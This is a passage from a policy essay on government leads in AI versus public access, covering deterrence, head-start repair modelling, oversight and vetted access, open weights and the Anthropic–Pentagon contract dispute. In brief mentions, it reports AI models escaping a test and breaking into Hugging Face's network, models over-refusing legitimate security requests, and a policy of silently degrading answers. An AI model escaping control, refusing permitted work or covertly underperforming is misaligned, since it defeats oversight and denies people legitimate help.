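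*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence of this kind as promising but uncertain. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only missiles could stop them, and a missile strike on a nuclear power's data centre could lead to nuclear war. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that racing to beat an adversary could also greatly increase threats to democracy and the danger of losing human control over AI.

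These replies are strong against an attempt to get decisively ahead but much weaker against an attempt to keep up, because a government with no advanced AI would struggle to deter anyone. But a government doesn't have to keep its own citizens behind to keep up with China. Hendrycks and his co-authors want countries to compete in making chips and drones instead of trying to be the only one with capable AI.

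### Keeping order at home

Thomas Hobbes argued that people need a state strong enough to stop them from harming one another. Samuel Hammond, who later worked on the narrow-corridor paper with Bullock and colleagues, applies this idea to AI in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a set of essays published by the Foundation for American Innovation. He argues that when a technology makes it easier for people to harm each other, societies tend to end up with either civil conflict or a harsh enforcer.

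In his first essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond imagines that everyone can suddenly buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. People could stop caring about privacy or line their homes with metal, or the government could ban the glasses and create a powerful agency to inspect everybody's eyewear. Hammond prefers protection to inspection, so he wants defensive AI to develop quickly. He warns that if attackers' tools spread faster than defences, releasing every model openly could bring about the surveillance state that supporters of open release fear.

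A commenter on *Would concentration of power be bad* argues the opposite. He says rulers exploited ordinary people until firearms let a peasant kill a knight. He thinks the public's political power comes from its ability to threaten rulers, so if only the government could threaten force, it would have no reason to treat people well, and he gives North Korea as an example. He welcomes cheap weapons that favour attackers, because a small group could use them to harm a powerful state but not to defeat it.

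This goes too far. A strike or a mass refusal to pay taxes can threaten a ruler without killing anyone, and a cheap biological weapon would give the same leverage to a violent sect as to an oppressed majority. But he is right that a government nobody can resist is dangerous, and keeping order doesn't require one. The police need to be stronger than any gang, militia or company they may have to confront, but not stronger than the rest of society combined, which is the limit set by the coalition test. Police forces also have large staffs, legal powers and records, so they can often keep order with the same AI everyone else has.

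### A state that cannot keep up

Hammond's more original worry is that society's use of AI will outpace the state's. He expects companies to adopt AI much faster than governments, and constitutional rights to limit governments further. If AI could detect lies reliably, for example, the Fifth Amendment would still protect an American suspect from having to give evidence against himself. The law also forbids employers to demand lie-detector tests, but Hammond doubts that anyone could enforce that ban once employers could detect lies from a secret recording of an employee's face.

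Hammond's third essay for the Foundation for American Innovation uses ride-hailing as a small example. In markets such as New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and private apps took over much of the regulation that a public commission had handled. He imagines the same happening to tax collection, courts and policing. In his scenario, tax accountants use AI to make everyone's affairs too complicated to audit, AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and rich neighbourhoods buy their own security. He expects governments to be tempted to clamp down once they notice they are losing control.

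Hammond wants governments to adopt AI themselves and give up the functions it makes obsolete, rather than hold the public back. This would help the many agencies whose staff have worse AI than they could buy at home, without making anyone else wait for a model.

His prediction that AI will weaken the state is also uncertain. He describes his timeline, which runs past 2040, as informed speculation. He also cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that the American federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and the telegraph made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. AI could strengthen governments in the same way, particularly since it greatly lowers the cost of reading records.

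### Whether companies would be worse

If the government doesn't have the strongest AI first, a few companies with unelected leaders probably will. Bengio wants governments to have "substantial visibility and control" over these companies. He suggests that governments and companies could develop the most advanced models together under government security, with safe products spun off for the market.

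Companies and governments answer to the public in different ways, and each way can fail.

| | AI company | Elected government |
|---|---|---|
| What people can do if they object | Use another supplier, sue, resign or ask for regulation | Vote, protest or sue |
| Main legal limits | Ordinary law and contracts | Ordinary law and the constitution |
| What outsiders can see | What the company publishes or the law requires | Public records, but little classified work |
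| Power over people | It can refuse service or misuse data | It can also tax, search and arrest |
| When the checks are weakest | No other supplier has a comparable model | The work is secret, or elections have stopped being fair |

Hammond notes that private companies don't have to respect people's rights in the way governments do. He also thinks they can be easier to trust, because they have reputations and contracts to protect, face competitors, and can lose unhappy customers. This is much less reassuring when one company has a model that nobody else can match, since customers then have nowhere else to go. Voters likewise can't object to a secret government programme if they don't know it exists.

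The biggest difference between a government's lead and a company's is who can step in. The police can arrest the head of a company who uses AI to commit crimes, but they work for a head of government who does the same. A lead is therefore more dangerous in a government's hands, as long as the government is independent of the company and can understand what the company is doing. If the two work closely together, people may lose protection from both, because the company can collect data that the constitution stops the government from collecting and then sell it to the government.

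A government can hold companies to account without overtaking them in AI capability. It needs early access to test their models and the authority to act on what it finds, but it doesn't have to keep those models from anyone else for long. Bengio wants new checks to prevent any individual, company or government from abusing advanced AI, and suggests publicly funded non-profit laboratories in several countries that operate independently of governments.

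Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* similarly proposes publicly owned AI under democratic oversight, and non-profit developers like the one behind Firefox. Its outlook for open-weight models is less hopeful, because free operating systems have existed for decades without ending the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google.

### Leading rivals without leading citizens

Bostrom distinguishes dangers posed by individuals from dangers posed by conflict between states. Preventing one person from releasing a virus may require close control of citizens, but watching citizens does little to prevent war between governments and might even make war worse. He points out that the bloodiest wars in history depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. A government that cites China as a reason for better surveillance at home therefore has to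 explain how that surveillance would help against China.

Whether a government can lead its rivals without leading its citizens depends on the kind of lead.

| Kind of lead | Can citizens share it without giving it to rivals? |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Mostly yes. A country can build more data centres and let its own firms and universities use them. |
| Quality | Partly. Citizens can use a model online while the company guards its weights, but foreign agents can open accounts too. |
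| Safeguards | Only with people the company or government has checked. One spy with an account could obtain a working attack. |
| Knowledge | Rarely, if it means sharing the method. Often, if it means sharing the protection. |

A few thousand foreign accounts would not give a rival as much as a whole country gains from using a good model every day. They could help the rival train a cheaper copy, so companies would have to watch for unusually large numbers of requests. By contrast, a rival needs to obtain a software exploit only once.

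When secrecy is necessary, the government can often still share the benefit, as the NSA and IBM did with DES. A government that finds a flaw in hospital software can have the maker fix it without explaining how to exploit it. This protects citizens and keeps the method from rivals, at least until someone works it out by studying the fix.

Secrecy may also fail against the rivals it is meant for. Hendrycks and his co-authors think it is implausible that AI companies could keep their secrets from the most capable foreign intelligence services without years of extreme effort. They write that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that forcing them out would send their talent abroad. They would aim instead for security that stops terrorists. If they are right, a very secret national project could hide its work from the public while China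 learned much of it.

A government could instead keep its lead and promise to use it only abroad. This protects citizens less, because the government would have to keep its promise in the next emergency. Hammond writes that many American security measures introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001 stayed in place when the fear of terrorism faded, and that officials have repurposed some of them for domestic threats.

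### What to settle before allowing a lead

Much of this dispute depends on facts about a particular capability, so a minister or legislator can make progress without deciding whether Bostrom's hypothesis is true. Five questions cover most of what they need to consider.

The people who would have to repair the affected systems are best placed to judge whether a capability mainly helps attackers or defenders. They can estimate how long a fix would take, how many systems would get it, and how many never could. If they can fix most systems within weeks, a short head start may turn a dangerous capability into a useful one, but a head start achieves little if they have no fix to offer.

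Open-weight models, foreign companies and independent discovery all limit how long a restriction on public access can work, because they can give outsiders the same capability. If attackers will have the capability in five months, a two-year restriction does nothing to stop them for the last 19 months.

An agency that asks for a model should have to name the domestic uses it wants. Letting an agency search its own network for flaws hardly threatens anyone, but a police force could use the same model to break into phones. An agency that asks for a model only to test it doesn't need permission to use it in investigations.

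Someone outside the executive branch should check the government's lead, with access to the same model and to records of how the agency uses it. The boards that decide which software flaws the American government keeps secret would not qualify, because all their members belong to the executive branch. The lack of a suitable checker is a reason to shorten the lead or refuse it.

A restriction that gives the government a lead should end on a fixed date unless somebody outside the agency that benefits votes to continue it. If officials have to act to end a restriction, they can keep it by doing nothing. Trump's June order set no end date for the public's wait.

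Based on the first two answers, a reasonable rule is that the head start should last until named people have finished a particular repair or until attackers would probably have obtained the capability elsewhere, whichever comes first. The other three answers can shorten that period or rule out a head start entirely, but a harmless domestic use does not by itself justify making the public wait.

### A worked case: 60 days to repair software

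Suppose a company builds a model that is much better than any other at finding software flaws. The company proposes to give it to software makers, operators of important systems and the government 60 days before releasing it to the public. The numbers in this example are assumptions.

- One million computers have the flaws that the model finds.
- Software makers publish fixes on the first day.
- On 900,000 ordinary computers, half of those still unrepaired install the fixes every 30 days.
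- The other 100,000 are hard to update, like those in a waterworks, and half of those still unrepaired install the fixes each year.
- An open-weight model catches up after 4 to 7 months. AISI measured lags in this range for hacking skill in 2026, but this model's lag could differ.
- Attackers get the capability when the company releases its model or when an open-weight model catches up, whichever comes first.

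After 60 days, the ordinary computers have had two rounds of repairs, which leaves 225,000 of them exposed. About 89,000 of the hard-to-update ones are also still exposed, for a total of about 314,000. The table gives the results for other periods, counting a month as 30 days.

| Head start | Computers exposed when it ends | When attackers get the capability | Computers exposed at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
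| 30 days | 544,000 | 30 days | 544,000 |
| 60 days | 314,000 | 60 days | 314,000 |
| 6 months | 85,000 | 4 to 6 months | 136,000 to 85,000 |
| 2 years | 25,000 | 4 to 7 months | 136,000 to 74,000 |

Extending the head start from 30 to 60 days would protect about 230,000 more computers. Another two months would protect a further 178,000, or about 89,000 a month. After that the gains are small, and they disappear as soon as an open-weight model catches up. At six months, 71,000 of the 85,000 computers still exposed are hard to update. Their owners probably need money for new equipment more than extra time.

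On these assumptions, the 60-day plan is reasonable. Thirty days would be too short unless the most important systems could install the fixes first. Six months might be defensible, but an outside body should make the case for it after checking the actual repair rate near the end of the first 60 days. Two years would be hard to defend as protection for software, because attackers could use an open-weight model for the last 17 to 20 months of that period while the public waited for the company's model.

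A government could try to make the two-year restriction work by banning open-weight models as well, but it would have trouble stopping foreign companies from publishing them. If it succeeded, and hacking ability kept doubling every 4.7 months, its model could eventually handle hacking tasks about 34 times as long as the public's could. That policy would be very different from a head start for repairs and would need its own justification.

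The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If software makers need 30 days to write the fixes, a 30-day head start protects nobody and a 60-day one leaves 544,000 computers exposed. It would take a 90-day head start to do as well as in the original case. Attackers can also study each fix and turn it into an attack using models they already have, so some attacks would start before the 60 days were over. Repairs could also easily be slower than assumed, since WannaCry spread around the world 59 days after Microsoft released a fix.

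The case also depends on who gets the model. A head start for the government alone would repair very little commercial software, because agencies don't write the fixes for it. An agency might also want to keep some of the flaws for spying. If it withheld 20 of them (another assumed number), every computer with those flaws would still be exposed after 60 days, however quickly its owner installed the other fixes. A decision-maker could therefore require the government to report every flaw it finds with the model during the head start. Otherwise, the usual process for keeping flaws secret would let the government prepare attacks while the public waits.

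### The same case with biological weapons

Now suppose the model's dangerous skill is guiding someone with little training through the production of a deadly virus. A software update can't protect people from a virus. Assume, probably optimistically, that better vaccines, disease monitoring and protective equipment would spread at a steady pace and reach everyone in five years. Assume also that open-weight models catch up as quickly in biology as in hacking.

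| Head start | People still unprotected when it ends |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 98% |
| 60 days | 97% |
| 6 months | 90% |
| 2 years | 60% |

A 60-day delay would be nearly useless here. A two-year delay would help more, but only if nobody else released a model with the same capability. On the assumed lag, someone would release an open-weight model with that capability while about 90% of people were still unprotected. The restriction would therefore have to cover every developer and last until the defences were ready. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose an international agreement that nobody release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. China and the United States would both have reason to sign it, since neither gains from terrorists having such a model.

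A restriction this long still needs an expiry date. An outside body could review it every year and decide whether defences had improved enough to relax it. Without the review, officials could keep citing biological weapons to justify the restriction long after the danger had passed, or extend it to subjects that had little to do with these weapons.

The government would not need a lead over everyone else during those years. The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing these weapons, so the legitimate uses are defensive. Many people who work on vaccines and disease monitoring are outside government, and researchers at universities, hospitals and companies could use the unrestricted version under the same identity checks as government scientists. The company could release the rest of the model to the public immediately with the dangerous biology blocked, much as Anthropic did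 with Fable 5.

This works only if the block holds, and no company can yet rule out a jailbreak. A single failure could do far more harm in biology than in software, so officials might reasonably delay the whole model if testers could still get past the block easily. They could also rely on checks outside the model, since a company that makes DNA to order can refuse a dangerous sequence no matter which AI the customer used to design it.

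## Narrowing the gap by widening access

A government can lose its lead in AI without giving any up if other people get better AI. The narrowest approach is to equip the few thousand people who check the executive, and the widest is to let anyone download the model. Narrow measures are cheap and carry little risk of misuse, but they don't give most citizens better AI. Wide measures reach more people but are harder to undo.

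### Legislatures, courts and auditors

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar said she wanted the legislature and the judiciary to have excellent AI systems, "so that it's not just the executive". She would also like investigative journalists to have the best models. She was more confident about these aims than about any particular way of reaching them.

AI access for unclassified work costs little. The federal purchasing agency announced a deal that would let an agency in any of the three branches use Claude for up to a year for $1 (GSA, 2025). Heavy use would cost more. If Congress gave 2,000 oversight staff $1,000 of AI use each per month, it would pay $24 million a year, about an eighth of the maximum value of one of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI companies.

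Congress already has ordinary chatbots. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025 and that staff were using about half of them by August 2026. People familiar with House operations said the House moved quickly partly to keep pace with the executive branch, which Congress could not otherwise oversee effectively. But the House's Copilot will not criticise any party, politician or political group, which is a problem for a committee investigating a president, though staff can use ChatGPT or Claude instead.

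House spending on AI is modest. Gizmodo's *What Is Congress's Favorite AI Tool?* cites a CNBC analysis that found the House spent $113,740 on named AI vendors in the year to 31 March 2026. That figure excludes the Senate and free accounts.

Overseers have mostly had briefings on restricted models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) describes two classified sessions for a House committee's staff in April, while both companies were working to get federal agencies access to the models themselves. In May, members of the House Homeland Security Committee got what Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) calls a peek at Mythos. A briefing lets legislators ask questions, but their staff can't use it to test what an agency tells them.

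Access may not be the main obstacle for judges. Researchers at Northwestern University and the New York City Bar Association surveyed 502 randomly chosen federal judges in late 2025, and 112 replied, according to LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). More than 60% of respondents had used AI in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The survey report, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), puts weekly or daily use outside work at 38%. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the true figures could be lower.

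Judges have reasons to be cautious about AI. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that two federal judges had to answer a senator's questions about AI errors in their cases. The federal courts' administrative office issued guidance in July 2025 that allows judges to use AI, but declined to share the guidance. In Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, a judge calls the courts "woefully deficient" at vetting AI tools and training judges to use them. New Jersey's court administration, by contrast, built its own AI system for state judges.

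The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, uses AI mainly to get through large amounts of text. Its list, *Artificial Intelligence Use Cases*, includes tools that search audit findings and sort public comments by theme. These would help an auditor read an agency's files but not find a hidden loyalty in the agency's AI models. In March 2026, the Library of Congress asked for another $5.4 million to build an AI platform for Congress's researchers. Its acting head warned in Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) that without one, the library and Congress would both fall behind.

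Secrecy remains a separate obstacle. At a House hearing, bank regulators declined to detail how the largest banks were using Mythos, according to Punchbowl News' *Regulators dodge Qs on megabanks, Mythos*. After the June ban on Anthropic's newest models, members of Congress had to ask what analysis officials had done before imposing it. Even the Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Government and Anthropic*, wrote only that the Commerce Department had "reportedly" imposed the controls.

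By contrast, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs found that the department had given clinical staff AI chat tools without proper safeguards, as FedScoop reported. The inspector general's office has a legal right to inspect the department, and nothing in FedScoop's article suggests that the office needed better AI than the department had.

Overseers also depend on companies they are supposed to regulate. Anthropic spent nearly $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Quartz (2026). In the same article, Eric Petry of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, says legislators and their staff should try a range of AI products before they write rules for them. Using several suppliers would also make it harder for one company, or a president with influence over it, to cut off Congress's access.

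### Different capabilities for different people

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers share their models' capabilities with several independent parties, and that the parties vary by capability. The table lists their recommendations.

| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Usually the public. If that is too risky, company staff and board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
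| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, especially in AI companies and the military, then others |
| AI research | The developer's employees and its auditors |
| Military | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing development and use |

Forethought considers the risk of a coup worst when only one party can use a capability. Barring everyone from using it works only if the safeguards hold, because anyone who got around them would become the only user. Several parties should also monitor people who use hacking tools for defence, since someone who finds a flaw could exploit it instead of fixing it.

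Each additional holder is another possible source of a leak. If every holder had an independent 2% chance of leaking a capability in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak among ten holders would be about 18%. That risk may be acceptable for strategic advice but not for weapons design, which is roughly how the recommendations divide them. Adding holders also does little to protect against a coup unless they are independent of one another. Ten agencies that answer to the same president would still bring most of the extra risk of a leak.

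### Vetted access under published criteria

When OpenAI's models escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face needed AI to investigate the attack. American frontier models refused too many of its requests, so it used a Chinese model. Five senators described the case in a letter published in August (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Hugging Face had no quick way to prove that its need was legitimate.

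Vetted access is meant to solve this problem. People prove who they are and what they need, and the company gives them a model with fewer safeguards and keeps a record of how they use it. Unlike the trusted partner lists of 2026, vetted access would have public criteria and let rejected applicants appeal.

The senators' questions cover much of what such a scheme would need, although they did not design one. They asked the administration for its standards and legal authority for restricting a model, the names of the responsible officials, and the process by which a company can see the case against it, submit technical evidence and appeal. They also asked how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability too dangerous to release. They were mainly concerned with the companies and their customers. A scheme for researchers and journalists would need to give applicants the same rights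 and set a deadline for decisions, because access is of little use once a story or an attack is over.

The main costs of wider access are staff to check applicants and computing power to serve them. Limited computing power can put the government in competition with other users. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations. Officials cited security, but one source said the expansion could leave too little computing power for the government's own use, a claim Anthropic denied.

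Even fair criteria could work badly for journalists. A reporter investigating an intelligence agency would have to use an account that records every request, and those records could reveal the story and perhaps its sources. The company could encrypt the records and require a court order before officials saw them, though a secret order would still be a risk. Vetting also tends to favour people backed by an institution, so a freelance reporter or a volunteer who maintains open-source software may find it harder to qualify than a bank would.

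Researchers need to know when a company has limited a model's answers. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. While the policy was in force, a university team testing the model could have published misleading results without knowing it. Published criteria should therefore require the company to tell approved users when it has blocked or weakened an answer.

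### Fixed end dates

If a restriction on public access has an end date, it only delays that access. The rule would specify when the period starts, what the public gets when it ends and who can extend it. It costs the government nothing to administer, and it benefits everyone who can use the released model.

The period should start when the government first uses the model. If it starts when the trusted partners get access, officials can lengthen their own lead by delaying the partners. The rule also has to cover safeguards, because a company could otherwise meet the deadline with a version that blocks the subjects in which the government is ahead. Some of those blocks should stay, but someone should have to justify each one separately.

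Setting a date for each model's public release doesn't necessarily keep the gap small. Suppose the government gets a new model every three months and the public gets each one six months later. Every restriction would end on time, but the public would always be two models behind. With a delay of two months, the public would have the newest model for one month in every three. A legislature that wants to limit the gap therefore has to base the delay on how often new models arrive, and shorten it if they arrive faster.

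Extensions can also become routine. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it put an expiry date on Section 215, which the NSA later used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress renewed the section repeatedly and let it lapse only in 2020. The expiry dates forced lawmakers to vote, which mattered a great deal after Edward Snowden revealed the programme. Before that, most people didn't know what the renewals allowed. An end date works much better if the people voting on an extension know how the government has used its lead.

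Ending a restriction doesn't oblige a company to sell anything. A company could decide that a model is too expensive to offer widely, or withdraw it just before the deadline. Forcing a private company to release its product would raise serious legal problems. A government could more easily bind itself by promising to stop using a model if neither it nor a comparable one is available to the public by the deadline. Agencies would resist losing a tool because of a company's commercial decision, and the promise would need exceptions for military work.

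### Public computing and public models

The measures so far depend on companies that have a model to share. In 2023 Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in Schneier on Security's *On the Need for an AI Public Option* that American federal agencies should develop their own models in the public interest, which any small business or non-profit could build on. They accepted that political constraints and a lack of competition might make these models worse than commercial ones, but thought wider access was worth the possible loss in quality.

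The price has since risen. Schneier and Sanders put the computing cost of training a competitive model at more than $100 million. By 2026 Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, put the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. He wants universities, companies, governments and donors to fund a shared research centre with frontier-scale computing, but concedes it would not match the largest labs' budgets. He hopes a smaller budget would push its researchers towards ideas the labs overlook.

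The main American effort is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time, data and models. In January 2023, a task force created by Congress recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, and a much smaller pilot began a year later. At current prices, the full sum might pay for one frontier model. It would support far more work if spent on computing time for academics who want to study or adapt existing models. Schneier and Sanders objected that the plan would mostly benefit big technology companies and leave the public without a model of its own.

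Other countries have gone further with public models, though on a smaller scale than the leading companies. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with open weights, training data and methods. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the biggest open-weight models. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer for researchers, has 5,448 AI chips, about one eighteenth as many as xAI had in a single data centre in 2024. The European Union plans several sites with around 100,000 chips each.

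A government could instead pay for people to use commercial models. Schneier and Sanders reject the related idea of the government licensing or buying companies' models, because the public would have no say in how those models are trained. But subsidies would help narrow the gap by giving people the better model. At $20 a month, NAIRR's $2.6 billion would have paid for about 1.8 million people's subscriptions for six years. Covering all of the roughly 265 million American adults at that price would cost about $64 billion a year, so the government would have to either limit the subsidy to people who could not otherwise pay or negotiate a large discount.

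*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) discusses a broader version, "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to a basic level of help from AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The paper suggests legally requiring these agents to act only in their users' interest. It also warns that a government that picks a single provider could lock people in and strengthen the largest companies.

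Who runs the service matters most for limiting government power. If a ministry runs the public's AI, officials may be able to read what people ask it, change its answers about the government or switch it off during a protest. A university or an independent public body would be safer, especially if its funding were guaranteed for several years.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights removes that dependence, because neither the developer nor an official can take the model back.

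A developer that releases a model's weights gives up some revenue, and users still have to run the model. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, that is $390,000 before electricity and staff. Most people would rent the model from a hosting company for far less. They would still depend on a company, but they could choose among many. Sharp and colleagues say that open weights shift the barrier from permission to computing power and expertise.

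Governments get published weights too, and they have more chips than almost anyone, so publication does little to narrow the quantity gap. It also gives the weights to attackers and, unlike the earlier measures, cannot be undone if it turns out badly.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offered a way to choose which technologies to spread in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He favors speeding up those that help defenders more than attackers, such as better protection against pandemics and more secure software. He argues that places that are easy to defend tend to be freer, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example. If he is right, spreading defensive tools would limit governments as well as criminals, because a well-defended population is harder to dominate.

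His standard is easy to apply to a tool with one purpose. A developer could, with little worry, publish a model that only repairs faulty code or detects new diseases. The standard is harder to apply to general models, because people can use the same weights to find a flaw whether they want to fix it or exploit it. The nearest equivalent for general models is to give defenders a head start.

### "Right to compute" laws

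Right-to-compute laws protect access that people already have. Montana passed the first in 2025. Under its Right to Compute Act, any state restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts use a similar test for laws that burden basic rights, and many laws fail it.

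The law costs the state very little and covers everyone in it, but in practice it helps people who can afford computers. It would give a newspaper a strong argument in court if state officials tried to limit what the paper ran on its own servers. It doesn't require companies to sell anyone a model. It can't override federal law, so it would not have kept Fable 5 available in Montana when the Commerce Department acted in June 2026. The law may most benefit data-centre operators who want to resist state regulation, including rules unrelated to the balance between citizens and government.

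### Tools for resisting surveillance

People can also narrow the gap with tools that make the government's AI less effective against them. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, an Oxford-led position paper by Barez, Friend and colleagues, calls on AI researchers to work on three kinds of protection.

Three kinds of technology could help narrow the gap. The first is stronger privacy protection, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to make it hard to tell whether a person's record was in the data. The second is explanation that a court could rely on, such as a statistical guarantee that a person's ethnicity had little influence on a risk score. The third is software that citizens use themselves, such as a phone app that alters faces in pictures so that recognition systems fail.

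The paper is a research agenda and acknowledges the limits of the methods it discusses. Adding noise to protect privacy makes models less accurate, and it doesn't protect people from a camera that the state has made compulsory. Officials could disclose only the favourable parts of an explanation. Face-altering tools may stop working when the recognition system improves, platforms may ban them, and the people who most need them may find them hardest to use.

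Two of the three, privacy and explanation, also need the government's cooperation. An agency has to build them into its own systems, or a court has to make it do so, and a government intent on abuse would avoid both. Barez and colleagues describe a Dutch welfare fraud detection system that members of parliament learned about only after leaks. Citizens don't need permission to run their own tools, so these are the most useful of the three where checks on the government have already failed.

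Barez and colleagues answer the objection that citizens will lose any such arms race by arguing that even partial success makes repression harder. They cite PGP, which encrypts messages, and Tor, which hides who is visiting which website. Both are good precedents, but a face is harder to protect than a message because a person can't change their face once the government has a clear photograph of it. Barez and colleagues also welcome models that run on people's own devices, but warn that these leave users exposed to pressure from local authorities.

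### Whether access gives power

Sharp and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that people with better AI will be better able to stand up to the state, as most of these measures assume. They distinguish between having an agent, the quality of that agent, and the number of agents a person can run. Quality includes the intelligence of the underlying model, the agent's speed and reliability, and the databases and tools it can reach. These advantages multiply, so someone with many good agents is much further ahead than someone who leads in only one respect. Two people with identical agents may also get very different results because one knows better what to ask for.

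On this account, giving everyone the same model equalises only part of one dimension, though it could still matter a lot. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which stronger agents consistently beat weaker ones in negotiations. But they also note that extra capability may bring diminishing returns on many tasks, in which case a cheap, adequate agent would give people most of the benefit.

The paper is mainly about individuals and firms. People dealing with a government also lack data and legal authority. A citizen's AI agent can't read the intelligence file that put its user on a watchlist, and it can't order an official to testify. A better model would improve the citizen's complaint, but the agency could still ignore it.

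Access to AI helps most where people already have a legal right that is too expensive or tedious to use. Suppose a benefits agency gets 50,000 of its million decisions a year wrong, and 2% of the people affected appeal. The agency then faces 1,000 justified appeals. If a free AI agent filled in the forms and 40% appealed, the agency would face 20,000, and careless decisions would become expensive. This would be true even if the agency had the same model or a better one.

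The agency could respond by using its own agents to reject appeals in bulk, and the tribunals might be overwhelmed, so the result also depends on whether an independent person hears the cases. Hadshar also warns that plotters, as well as citizens, can use tools that help people organise. If the law gives no right of appeal, or lets the agency keep its reasons secret, the free agent can do almost nothing to help.

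## Limiting what a government may do with its lead

Wider access can shrink a government's lead but not remove it, because only the state has its secret records, its police and, in some cases, its own versions of commercial models. People can still try to limit how officials use that lead. Each limit needs someone to enforce it, and others can undo most of them.

| Limit | Who can enforce it | Who can remove it |
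|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The company, by refusing service or suing | The company, by waiving them, or the government, by changing supplier |
| Limits built into the model | The developer, through training and monitoring | The developer, or anyone who has the weights and can retrain the model |
| Several independent suppliers | Procurement officials, or the legislature through the budget | The same officials, unless a statute binds them |
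| A cap on the military AI one person may direct | Other commanders, and the engineers who build the controls | A head of government who can change the controls |
| Surveillance statutes | Courts, if somebody is able to sue | The legislature, or executive lawyers who reinterpret the law |
| Oversight of classified systems | Legislative committees and inspectors general | Whoever can dismiss the overseers or deny them information |
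| The White House accord | The companies that signed it | Any of those companies |

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was already supplying the Pentagon when they disagreed over how the military could use Claude. According to a company court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 on having Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop all but two restrictions. It still would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that choose and attack targets without a human.

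The company's chief executive gave a different reason for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for defence, but thought current models were too unreliable to control them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve them. Fortune (2026) reported that the limits were in both the contract and the safeguards Anthropic had trained into the model.

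Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the military had no interest in doing either, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal (DW, 2026). He still wanted permission for "all lawful purposes" and said no company would dictate how the Pentagon made operational decisions (post quoted in Common Dreams, 2026).

By 4 March 2026 the disagreement over surveillance had narrowed to a phrase. thezvi's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6* reprints an email in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Amodei that they were "very close". Michael wanted the clause on bulk data collection to read "in accordance with" the law instead of "only as permitted under" it. On a natural reading, Anthropic's wording would have allowed collection only where a law permitted it, while Michael's would also have allowed it where the law was silent.

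The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth notified Anthropic that it was a supply-chain risk, a label no American company had publicly received before. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Contractors could still use Claude for other customers, as shown by a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Trump had separately told all federal agencies to stop using Claude.

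OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, describes the terms in Windows on Theory. The agreement rules out domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of data about Americans that anyone can buy, and forbids using the models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. It lets OpenAI keep its safeguards and station its engineers with the military. At the time, OpenAI did not plan to work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, and its leaders promised to announce any change.

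The Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that look much like the ones it punished Anthropic for. The two agreements may differ more than the published excerpts suggest, since small differences in wording could matter as much as they did in Michael's email. But the resemblance makes it harder to believe that the limits alone caused the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

#### Two courts, two laws

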